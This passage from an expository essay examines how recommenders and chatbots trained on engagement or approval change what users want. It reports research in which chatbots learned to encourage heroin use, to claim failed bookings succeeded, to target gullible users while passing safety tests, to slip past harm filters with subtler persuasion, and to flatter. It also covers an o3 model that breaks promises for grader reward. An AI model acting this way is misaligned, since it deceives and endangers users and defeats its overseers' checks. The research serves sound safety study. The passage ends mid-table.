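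Better simulated users would help, but current ones are weakest at reproducing the differences between users that could give a recommender an incentive to change them. KuaiSim, a simulator built from a short-video platform's logs, models clicks, likes, comments and the moment when a user leaves. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) found that clicks in KuaiSim varied little from user to user. A recommender rewarded for clicks would therefore gain little there by turning one sort of user into another, so good behaviour in the simulator would be weak evidence of good behaviour on a platform.

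Language models can also simulate users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives simulated users personas and memories, then compares how different recommenders narrow the range of content they see. This comparison doesn't show whether a recommender learns to change users for later gain. In *PsyBer-Agent*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) write that most such simulated users respond realistically in the short term but don't capture fatigue, mood and shifting preferences. Zhang and colleagues give each user three changing internal states and calibrate them against real logs, which is a step towards a fair test of whether recommenders learn to change users.

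Even on a real platform, it can be hard to tell whether users' tastes have changed or the recommender just has better data about them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a platform temporarily showed people more of one category of content. Their feeds remained different afterwards. The study attributes this lasting effect to the recommender, not to a change in people's tastes. The recommender had rarely shown these users the category, so it had little data on whether they liked it until the experiment provided some. To test which explanation is right, researchers could afterwards show everyone the same neutral selection and compare what they choose.

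## Predicting and penalising changes in what users want

Showing everyone the same neutral selection can reveal whether their tastes have changed, but only after the fact. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict such changes before anyone deploys a new recommender, and to train the recommender to avoid the worrying ones. The usual measures of engagement don't count preference change as either good or bad, so a system could replace everything a user cares about and still score well if the user kept clicking.

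Predicting changes in preferences worked fairly well on simulated users. Deciding which changes are worrying is much harder, because it requires a baseline for how a person's preferences would otherwise have developed, and the same change can be worrying under one reasonable baseline but not under another.

### Inferring preferences from choices

The method represents a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, and each item as a matching list, x. Engagement with the chosen item x_t is

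r(u_t) = u_t · x_t

Dean and Morgenstern also used this measure of liking, which is high when the item has the features the user likes. At each step, the recommender shows a *slate* (a list of items), and the user picks one. The platform records the slates and choices but never observes u_t.

The first step is to infer u_t, which takes a *choice model*, an assumption about how preferences turn into choices. Carroll and colleagues assume that the probability of picking an item x is proportional to

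(share of x in the slate) × exp(β u_t · x)

β sets how reliably people pick what they like. At β = 0 they ignore their preferences, and at a high β they nearly always choose their favourite. A neural network takes a user's history of slates and choices and outputs a probability for each set of preferences the user might now have. The choice model converts these probabilities into a prediction of the next click, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the clicks in the data. The network therefore learns how preferences change, whereas Evans and Kasirzadeh had to write the rule for this into their simulated users.

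The choice model is still an assumption, but without one a click could equally well come from a strong preference or an accident. Even with a model, different beliefs about a user's preferences can imply exactly the same choices, and then they can't be distinguished using any amount of click data.

The second step simulates a recommender that nobody has deployed yet. The new recommender picks a slate, the network samples a plausible user choice, both are added to the history, and the network updates its estimate of the user's preferences. Repeating this many times gives a forecast of how those preferences would change. Existing users have already spent time with the old recommender, which may have changed them, so the method adds two more networks. One uses later behaviour to estimate what the user wanted at the start, and the other simulates forwards from that estimate.

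### Safe shifts and the penalty

The third step compares the forecast with *safe shifts*, which are preference changes that the designers are willing to trust. Carroll and colleagues say other changes deserve a closer look, but do not claim that all of them are bad. They propose two kinds of safe shift. The first is no change from the user's initial preferences, u_0. The second is *natural preference shifts*, the changes that would happen if the recommender showed random items.

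The distance between a forecast and a safe shift is

D = Σ E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe]

where the sum runs over all time steps. The item x_t is what the user picks under the new recommender, u_t is what they have come to want under it, and u_t^safe is what they would have wanted after the safe shift. D is large when people like what they choose but would not have liked it if their preferences had developed in the safe way.

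The last step subtracts both distances from the training objective, with weights ν₁ and ν₂. Because each distance already contains the engagement term, the result simplifies after rescaling to

maximise Σ E[x_t · u_t + ν₁′ x_t · u_0 + ν₂′ x_t · u_t^random]

The recommender now has to choose content that suits three versions of the same user: the user today, the user at sign-up, and the user as a random feed would have left them. The experiments weight all three equally, which amounts to subtracting a third of each distance.

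### The cost of the penalty

Nobody can look up a real person's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. These preferences start at around 130°. Users choose more predictably when their preferences are near 80°, and much more predictably near 270°, which produces more engagement. They also tend to adopt preferences that suit the content they expect to see. The researchers chose these settings so that a recommender planning ahead would gain engagement by shifting users' preferences.

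On a random feed, most users drifted towards 80°. The recommender trained with reinforcement learning drove them the other way, to 270°, and a myopic one did the same less strongly. An item at 270° is worth 1 to someone whose preferences point there, but −0.77 to someone still at 130° and −0.98 to someone at 80°. That is why the unpenalised reinforcement learner does so badly in the second and third rows of this table:

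| Chosen items judged by | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Myopic, penalised | Reinforcement learning, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The penalty lowers the reinforcement learner's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree. The penalised learner's engagement is only 8% below that of the ordinary myopic recommender. Surprisingly, the penalised myopic recommender does better than the unpenalised one on every measure, including engagement. This may be luck, since it pursues the new objective without planning, which Carroll and colleagues say makes its behaviour somewhat arbitrary.

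The rise in the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the training succeeded, but it is weak evidence that the policy is safer or that users are better off. The score is the sum of the three quantities that the penalised policy was trained to maximise, with the same weights. The other evidence is a set of plots based on the same standard, in which preferences stay closer to where they started and to where a random feed would have taken them.

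Subtracting the table's second row from its first gives D, the distance from initial preferences, which is 7.57 for the unpenalised reinforcement learner and −0.93 for the penalised one. A negative distance means that the chosen items suit users' initial preferences better than their current ones. Oddly, the formula counts this as a merit, so the penalised recommender gets a better score for serving preferences its users no longer have.

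A real platform would have to rely on the learned network throughout. When Carroll and colleagues trained both reinforcement learners inside the learned simulation, the penalised one still scored far higher on users' true preferences, 15.52 against 3.36. The network ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised one's score at 7.17, more than double the true figure. Its estimate was worst for the unpenalised recommender, the one an auditor would most want to catch, as one would expect from extrapolation error. An auditor could use such a network to compare two candidates, but should not rely on it to judge whether either one passes a fixed threshold.

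The test conditions were also favourable. Half of the training data came from a recommender that showed a random selection 80% of the time, and real platforms have little such data. The method still worked with a somewhat inaccurate choice model, but it got worse as the inaccuracy grew. The simulated users had to pick something from every slate. Their preferences also changed only through their expectations about the feed, whereas real people also change their minds when they learn about the world.

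### Compared with what?

Suppose that all these estimates were perfect. The penalty would still depend on which changes the designers had called safe.

A baseline fixed at a person's initial preferences leaves no room for growth. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude, and warn that a system following it blindly would actively try to keep people the same. Initial preferences can also be mistaken. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026), an economics paper, models people who have to discover their own tastes by experience. Whether they succeed depends on the pattern of what they try. A person who has only seen comedies with the same actor cannot tell whether they like comedies or the actor, and more such films will not help. Trying goods one at a time teaches people the most, while a designer with other aims can arrange their experience so that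 they stay wrong about their tastes. A measured shift away from initial preferences may therefore be a discovery of existing tastes rather than a change in them, and D does not distinguish between the two.

Natural preference shifts allow for growth, but only the growth that a random feed would produce. Carroll and colleagues had in mind a more attractive ideal, the way someone's preferences would evolve if they could take in everything available and choose freely among it. Nobody can do that, so the researchers settled for random slates, which at least remove the recommender's influence over what appears. But a random feed's contents still depend on what people happen to upload, and its users might otherwise have been reading a book or talking to a friend. In the simulation, content was spread evenly around the circle, yet the random feed moved most people a long way towards one particular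 spot. It is hard to see why that drift is more natural than any other.

A small example shows how much depends on the choice. Describe a user's taste by two numbers, the first for politics and the second for cooking. She joins a news app caring only about cooking, (0, 1). After an election year on the app, her taste is (0.6, 0.8). On a random feed it would have been (0.8, 0.6), because the whole catalogue was full of the election. She now clicks on a political article, (1, 0), which is worth 0.6 to her. The formula for D gives:

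| Baseline | Value of the article under the baseline | D | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences, (0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 | The app pushed her towards politics |
| Random feed, (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | −0.2 | The app held her back from politics |

Both verdicts are correct, but one concerns how far she has moved since she joined, and the other concerns how the app compares with an unselected feed. If she had clicked on a recipe instead, both signs would have flipped, because D measures a shift only through the items the user happens to pick.

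Perhaps a system's influence should be measured against what would happen if it were inactive. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define influence as any departure from how a person's preferences would evolve if the system did nothing at every step. For a chatbot, doing nothing could mean staying silent, but its meaning is less clear for a feed, since a user who finds a blank page will probably open a rival's app. They admit that inaction is hard to define in practice, and argue that designers should be especially cautious where it is especially hard to define.

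*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* suggests another candidate. It models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their "innate preferences", and draws on hedonic adaptation, the psychological idea that people drift back to a baseline opinion once a temporary influence ends. If that were generally true, a platform could measure its influence by giving users a break from recommendations and seeing where their opinions settled. But some changes last, and these would become part of the baseline.

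Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give up on finding one baseline for everything. They would limit a system's total influence to a budget B:

Σ d(average preferences under the system, average preferences under the baseline) ≤ B

Here d is some measure of distance, and a second limit stops the system from using up the budget too quickly. The baseline depends on the setting. For educational software it might be a human tutor, because if the baseline were no teaching, every successful lesson would count against the budget. Kanwal and Tran also point out that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient when someone is already on a harmful course, as in addiction.

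This response is sensible, but it leaves the hardest decision to whoever picks the baseline. A company could choose its competitors' feeds as the baseline and find that its own influence was close to zero. Using averages creates another loophole. A recommender that was equally likely to push a moderate user to either political extreme would leave the average unchanged and use none of its budget. The 2024 definition avoids this by comparing the full range of ways a person might develop, but it then counts even trivial differences as influence.

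### Whose preferences judge the change

Since no baseline can settle whether a change was good, the obvious alternative is to ask the user. But the user may judge the change differently before and after it happens.

Carroll and colleagues made this precise in their 2024 paper by extending the Markov decision process. They made the reward function depend on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same event may therefore score differently under two states of mind. The system's actions can change θ as well as the environment. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under every θ the person could reach.

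In one of their examples, a system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob never wants to see conspiracy content, even if he were to become a believer, but once converted he always wants to see it, even if he were to lose his faith. Suppose the system scores each moment by what Bob wants at that moment. It loses 100 points for the first exposure, because the original Bob hates it, and gains 100 for each later one, because the believer loves it. The second exposure cancels the loss, and from the third onwards the system's total score from converting him is positive.

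Most readers will side with the original Bob. But if we replace the conspiracy theories with difficult novels, which Bob dislikes until he has read a few and then would not want to give up, the influence looks like education, even though every number can stay the same. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with different stories, and conclude that the formal structure of a case is sometimes not enough to determine the right verdict.

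They then compare eight possible objectives:

| What judges the system's actions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Their preferences at the end | Any change is fine if they end up approving of it |
| Their preferences at the start | People get locked in, or pushed into things they will hate |
| The preferences they would have had without the system | The system cannot help them improve on that course |
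| Their preferences at each moment, provided these develop as they would have without the system | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| Their preferences at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set of preferences they could come to have, each with a veto | Doing nothing is often the only option left |

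Judging outcomes by people's initial preferences can give a system a reason to change people, even though it seems the safest way to remove any such reason. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to become a poet but would dislike the life if he became one. A system that judged outcomes by his original preferences would urge him to become a poet and then to remain one, even though he was miserable throughout.

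The veto in the last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy passes only if, for every θ the person could reach, its expected reward is at least as high as that of doing nothing. This allows influence that every version of the person would welcome, such as some good teaching. But versions of the person that only manipulation could produce can also veto a policy, and when the versions disagree sharply, as Bob's do, only inaction passes.

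The penalised objective of 2022 is the sum of three objectives in this table, those based on users' preferences at each moment, at the start, and without the system (approximated by a random feed). Carroll and colleagues described the sum as a way of hedging their bets. That is reasonable, since a policy that does very badly by one of the three will tend to score badly overall. But the three objectives can still conflict, and the weights determine how much of what users want now is given up for what they wanted earlier.

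The 2024 argument assumes that the system knows everyone's preferences and how they will change, so better estimates of them would not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably well without any theory of changing selves.

More information about the change can settle some cases. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should not, on average, make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape what they want. This rule distinguishes Bob's two stories, because conspiracy theories would give him false beliefs and novels need not. It doesn't settle the cases of Derek or the cook who became interested in politics, since neither has to be wrong about any fact. Another of their rules requires that people, looking back at the end, endorse the whole course of events. On its own, this rule would allow Bob's conversion,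 so they combine it with limits on influence.

### Preferences about preferences

People also have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that these should settle which changes are acceptable. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure, and someone who hates exercise and dislikes that about themselves has what might be called a guilty hatred. Meta-preferences can also concern the future. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a recommender that changed this preference with well-chosen recipes would be helping its user.

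Ashton and Franklin think that penalising the wrong kind of shift is promising, but that random slates are an inadequate way to define the right kind. Some users welcome a change that the recommender caused, and causal analysis cannot establish whether they do. In the news example, neither baseline matters much if the reader had wanted to become more interested in politics.

People may also care about *how* their preferences change. Many would be happy to acquire a taste by exploring but not to have a company instil the same taste in them. Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for consent, much as film classifications warn viewers about content before they watch. A platform could also show users the preferences it has inferred, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let them say whether these fit.

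Ashton and Franklin raise the most serious objection themselves. A recommender that must respect meta-preferences has an incentive to change those too, after which it can change ordinary preferences with the user's approval. They reply that meta-preferences are more stable and usually change only after something as drastic as a chronic illness. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. This stability makes manipulation harder, but the claim is about people in ordinary life, and they concede that nobody knows how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences. Appealing to even higher-level preferences does not help either, because a system might influence those too.

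Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that their formalism handles meta-preferences poorly. It can score a state of affairs but not a change from one state of mind to another, and they suggest extending it so that people can approve or disapprove of the change itself. Kanwal and Tran instead use "meta-preferences" to mean rules that designers impose on a system, such as the influence budget, and an individual user may share none of them.

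### Asking people what they want to want

Clicks are a poor guide to meta-preferences. In Brown's article on authenticity, a user scrolls past one video and watches another for twelve seconds. They may have enjoyed it, hated it, or been distracted by their spouse talking to them, or it may have caught their eye although they think such videos are a waste of time. The feed records twelve seconds in every case and serves more of the same. Behavioural data will miss a meta-preference that conflicts with behaviour, so the network in the 2022 method could not recover it from slates and choices.

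Brown builds on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which people simply have, and second-order desires, which they endorse on reflection. People are more authentic when the two agree, and Brown argues that feeds based on clicks and viewing time put them in conflict by design. As evidence that such conflicts are common, Brown cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. With no reward for doing so, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day.

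Platforms could instead ask users to predict what they will like. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) compared people's own predictions with those of a recommender on the film site MovieLens. A person's single guess about a film predicted their later rating better than all the system's signals combined, and adding the guess to those signals cut the prediction error by a quarter. However, users did not answer most requests for a guess, and those who felt surest were somewhat too optimistic. People can also predict whether they will enjoy a film much more easily than whether they will be glad to have become someone who enjoys such films.

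The second part of authenticity in Brown's account is self-understanding, which feeds can improve. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist labelled "sapphic". A penalty based on initial preferences would have discouraged those recommendations if they moved her away from what she had wanted before, even though, on Brown's view, they helped her to become more authentic.

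The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to learning about oneself in this way. Recommenders generalise from groups of similar people, and someone who lets such a generalisation determine what they want has stopped making up their own mind. Brown replies that the recommendations prompted a question that House answered herself, without deferring to the system. This is a good answer to Doyle, whose argument is about people who accept such generalisations without reflection. But users may still misunderstand why they see certain content. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim in London whose feed is full of conservative religious content. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts avoiding her relatives, when the recommendations are actually based on her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain which similarities lie behind a recommendation, although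 there is not yet a technical way to explain the most complex ones.

Brown also wants users to have more control over their feeds, but an anonymous reviewer pointed out a problem with this. If House had controlled her recommendations completely, she would probably never have asked for sapphic music, and the discovery might not have happened. Brown proposes controls that show users how the system groups them, for example by telling them that they often engage with content popular among LGBTQ+ people and asking whether they would like more. That would keep the chance of surprise. But the question could also give users an idea they didn't already have, particularly if the grouping is as misleading as Farah's. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research in which people formed their preferences while answering questions, and the wording and order of the questions changed what they said they wanted.

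## Language models trained on users' approval

A language model writes a new reply for each person instead of choosing among existing items and wordings, as a feed does, so it selects from a pool far larger than any catalogue. Even if only two words were plausible at each point in a 100-word reply, there would be about 10^30 possible replies.

No system could score every possible reply, so training works in rounds. The model writes a batch of replies, the training process adjusts the model towards those that earned the most approval, and the adjusted model writes the next batch. In the first section's illustration, adding items to a fixed pool soon brought little benefit. Repeated rounds can produce replies well outside the original pool, much as selective breeding can produce animals unlike any in the original herd.

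A familiar result of training on users' approval is *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed demonstration that such training can produce much more harmful behaviour, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training, to earn a thumbs up from simulated users. It learned to encourage drug use and to lie about bookings. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, it learned to recognise those users and behaved well with everyone else.

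### The training loop

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 different opening situations. Each round of training then had four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, for one or two exchanges each.
2. A language model playing the user rates every reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Out of 160 conversations, that makes ten of each, and the other 140 play no part.
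4. An algorithm called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) makes replies like the first group more probable and replies like the second group less probable.

The rounds continue until ratings stop rising. KTO suits this data because it needs only individual replies rated good or bad. The usual methods need people to compare two replies to the same message, which ordinary users rarely do.

When a chatbot is trained on users' approval, the target response is a high rating. Whatever it learns about how users react is stored in the chatbot itself, whereas Dezfouli and colleagues kept their user model in a separate network. The baseline is the same chatbot before this training.

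### Four settings

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as stealing or taking drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking help | Good news, although the booking tool always failed | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on actions | The user's good mood after taking a risk | To play down the risk so that the user takes it |
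| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before training, the chatbot's behaviour was almost entirely harmless, apart from some of its advice about what to do and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In therapy conversations on the most dangerous topics, the share of harmful replies to susceptible users reached 100%.

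One simulated user, a chef who had quit after a heroin overdose, was expecting a food critic and wondered about taking a little heroin to get through the evening. The trained chatbot called it a great idea. Another user, an organ transplant patient, was tempted to skip a day's medication. The chatbot suggested a break from the medication, then congratulated the patient on taking one.

These behaviours are different kinds of influence. Lying about a booking is deception. In one conversation, the reservation system returned an error that the user could not see, and the chatbot said it had reserved a table for the couple's anniversary. Leaving out a choice's drawbacks need not be deceptive, particularly when the user already knows them, as the transplant patient did. But the chatbot also told the patient it was sure that one missed dose would make little difference, which is false reassurance.

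When the chatbot agrees with users' politics, it can mislead them about itself even if it creates no false belief about the world. It agrees with socialists and the far right alike, so a user who takes its agreement for an independent opinion is mistaken. Klenk's indifference test covers all four settings, because the training rewarded approval whether or not users had good reasons for it.

Williams and colleagues call the chatbot's behaviour *feedback gaming* and distinguish it from tampering, which changes people in deeper and more lasting ways. Advice on actions comes closest to the tampering that Evans and Kasirzadeh simulated, because the chatbot gets users to do something that leads them to give higher ratings later. But this advice required hardly any planning. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm.

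### Two users in a hundred

Most people who ask for help with an addiction would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into *gameable* users, who gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and others, who preferred sound advice. The chatbot also saw notes about each user, which Claude had written to make gameable users seem gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others seem independent.

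When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot behaved harmfully towards them and appropriately with the others. The researchers gave it two versions of a user called Mateo, one independent and one gullible. Both had shouted at their sous-chef and snapped at their wife, and both wanted to control their anger. The chatbot encouraged the independent Mateo to explore the causes of his anger, but told the gullible one that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

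A short calculation shows why the chatbot has to be selective. Let q be the probability that a user is gameable, g the gain in ratings from a harmful reply if they are, and l the loss if they are not. A harmful reply pays when

q × g > (1 − q) × l

If the gain and loss are equal, manipulation is worthwhile only when q, the probability that the user is gameable, is above one half. Without any information about the user, q is 2%, so the chatbot does best not to manipulate. A cue would have to be 49 times as common among gameable users as among others to raise q to one half. The notes easily provided such a cue because Claude had written them separately for the two groups. Real profiles would rarely be so clear, so vulnerable people might be harder to identify than the experiment suggests.

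However, the cue does not have to relate to vulnerability. In one follow-up, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned this even faster. In another, both groups began identically and the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It was harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Half the users in these follow-ups were gameable, which made a weak cue much more useful than it would be if only 2% were gameable.

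In a forum post with the same title as the paper, the researchers suggest that the absolute number of gameable conversations matters more than their share. Similarly, a language model can learn to talk about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. If they are right, a model trained on a large service's conversations could learn to target a very small minority of users.

Companies also pay annotators to rate replies. Annotators have weaknesses too, but the model usually has no information about the individual who will rate its reply, so it can learn only tactics that work on annotators in general.

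### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried adding standard safety data, which recorded judgements about which of two replies was better or less harmful, to every round of training. This did little to reduce harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data.

They then had a larger model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving the judge a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and in another version they used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and filtering failed in two ways.

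In therapy talk and political questions, the judge identified most harmful replies, yet the chatbot still learned to produce them. Suppose three replies pass the filter, each slightly more indulgent and rated slightly higher than the last. None is harmful, but training on them makes the chatbot more indulgent, and the next round starts from there. In therapy talk, the judge eventually rejected almost everything the chatbot wrote. The judge would have worked better screening replies before users saw them, since it could block most of the harmful ones in these two settings.

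The judge was less useful in the other two settings because it often missed the problem. The researchers had told it that users could not see booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive. The filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. One user who wanted a film festival pass had worried that reading subtitles might be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the filtered chatbot agreed that it could be and suggested trying a shorter film first.

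Every statement in that reply may be true. The user would eventually have discovered a false booking, but might never discover why the chatbot had started to emphasise subtitles so much. The filter had removed the most easily detected behaviour but left room for a less obvious one.

### Tests that missed the harm

Would ordinary safety tests have caught these chatbots? Williams and colleagues ran three. The first measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user hints at an answer. The second measures whether its feedback on someone's work becomes more positive when, for example, the person says they like the work. The third measures how often at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic. Higher scores are worse:

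| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

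The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no worse on the tests than the original, and the one trained with safety data scored much better, although it remained harmful in therapy conversations. The test questions contain no sign of a gullible user, so they never trigger the behaviour. In the comments under the forum post, one of the researchers guessed that adding such a sign to every question would make the scores considerably worse. An outside tester would have to know which sign to add, and only the developer has the training conversations that could reveal it.

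Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not necessarily help either. When Williams and colleagues asked it to reason in a hidden scratchpad, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it wrote that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully if they took methamphetamine, then concluded that the doctors were wrong. The researchers call this *RL-induced motivated reasoning* (RL is reinforcement learning). It appeared even though the training had not involved written reasoning. An auditor who looked only for openly hostile plans would have found few, and such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

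### How far the result carries

The researchers designed the settings to make the problem possible. The booking tool never worked, and users who took a harmful risk had a good experience afterwards, which the researchers describe as unrealistic. Language models played all the users and supplied their ratings. As with Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, the result can't show how common such users are.

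The trained model was also small, with 8 billion parameters, though the same harms appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion. A more capable model might recognise a trick user or a bad argument more reliably, but it would also be better at recognising vulnerable people.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reviews experiments from 2025 in which real people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again. Brief conversations with such chatbots had made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. Ordinary users, not only a gullible few, can therefore approve of replies that don't benefit them. These experiments concern flattery and agreement, though, which are much milder than encouraging someone to take heroin.

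### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one real example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, 2 per cent of whom would be 10 million people. OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a passage reproduced in a 2025 post on its community forum.

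OpenAI later gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it does not establish how much the ratings contributed.

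OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy among its launch checks and released the update. The user trial was particularly unlikely to detect the problem because it relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and a model trained to win approval should do well on those measures.

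OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its checks and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It had recognised the problem within days, partly because the change was widespread. If the updated model had flattered only a small minority of users, neither the averages nor most testers' impressions would have changed much.

### Agreement that uses only true examples

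Batista and Griffiths describe sycophancy as "a bias in the selection of the data people see". A chatbot that finds examples to support a user's guess is like the feed in the second section that shows five favourable reports out of ten, but the user's guess determines which side the chatbot favours, so the chatbot need not have a particular belief to promote.

Their model assumes a user who reasons perfectly but believes that the examples are independent evidence. The user sees some initial data d₀, picks a hypothesis h* in proportion to its probability, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot draws its next example d₁ from what would be expected if h* were true. Averaged over all the hypotheses that users might pick and the examples they might get, the updated belief in any hypothesis h is

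E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

So people as a group learn nothing, but each person becomes more confident. Suppose A and B are equally likely and A is true. Half of users guess A and half guess B. Each user gets examples that fit their guess and becomes nearly certain of it. An unbiased source would lead almost everyone to A.

To test this, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people for a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence. Between rounds, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence.

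Someone who thinks the numbers must rise by two learns nothing useful from 8, 10, 12, which fits both their guess and the true rule. Different groups had different chatbots:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
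| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The random group had a neutral environment because its sequences did not depend on what anyone believed. Its members found the rule five times as often as people who used the chatbot with no special instructions. People did about as well with that chatbot as with one told to confirm their guesses. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised people's thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to show, and 11.8% of people found the rule.

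Random sequences even did better than deliberate contradiction, perhaps partly because a contradicting sequence such as 2, 8, 14 rules out "rising by two" but still fits "rising even numbers", while a random sequence can break both patterns.

The difference between the random and default groups is large, but Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison. They had planned to compare the contradicting and confirming groups, and the difference between those groups in how many people found the rule was not statistically significant. Before the final confidence rating, 16% of the random group dropped out, compared with 2% of the confirming group, so some of the most confused people may be missing. The puzzle is abstract, and people may hold on to political or personal beliefs differently.

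The experiment also cannot show that training on approval caused the default behaviour. A chatbot may instead treat a stated guess as something the user wants help checking. Whatever the cause, the chatbot can leave people more confident but no better informed without saying anything false.

### Learning to please the grader

In all these cases, it matters whether a model has learned a few habits that people reward or to work out what its judge wants and provide it. The second would carry over much more easily to new judges. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a way to tell the difference. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what is rewarded by its grader, meaning whatever process scores its output.

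They changed that belief and checked whether the model's behaviour changed too. They wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents stating that the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise it as a test.

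They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could not finish the job without it. It broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
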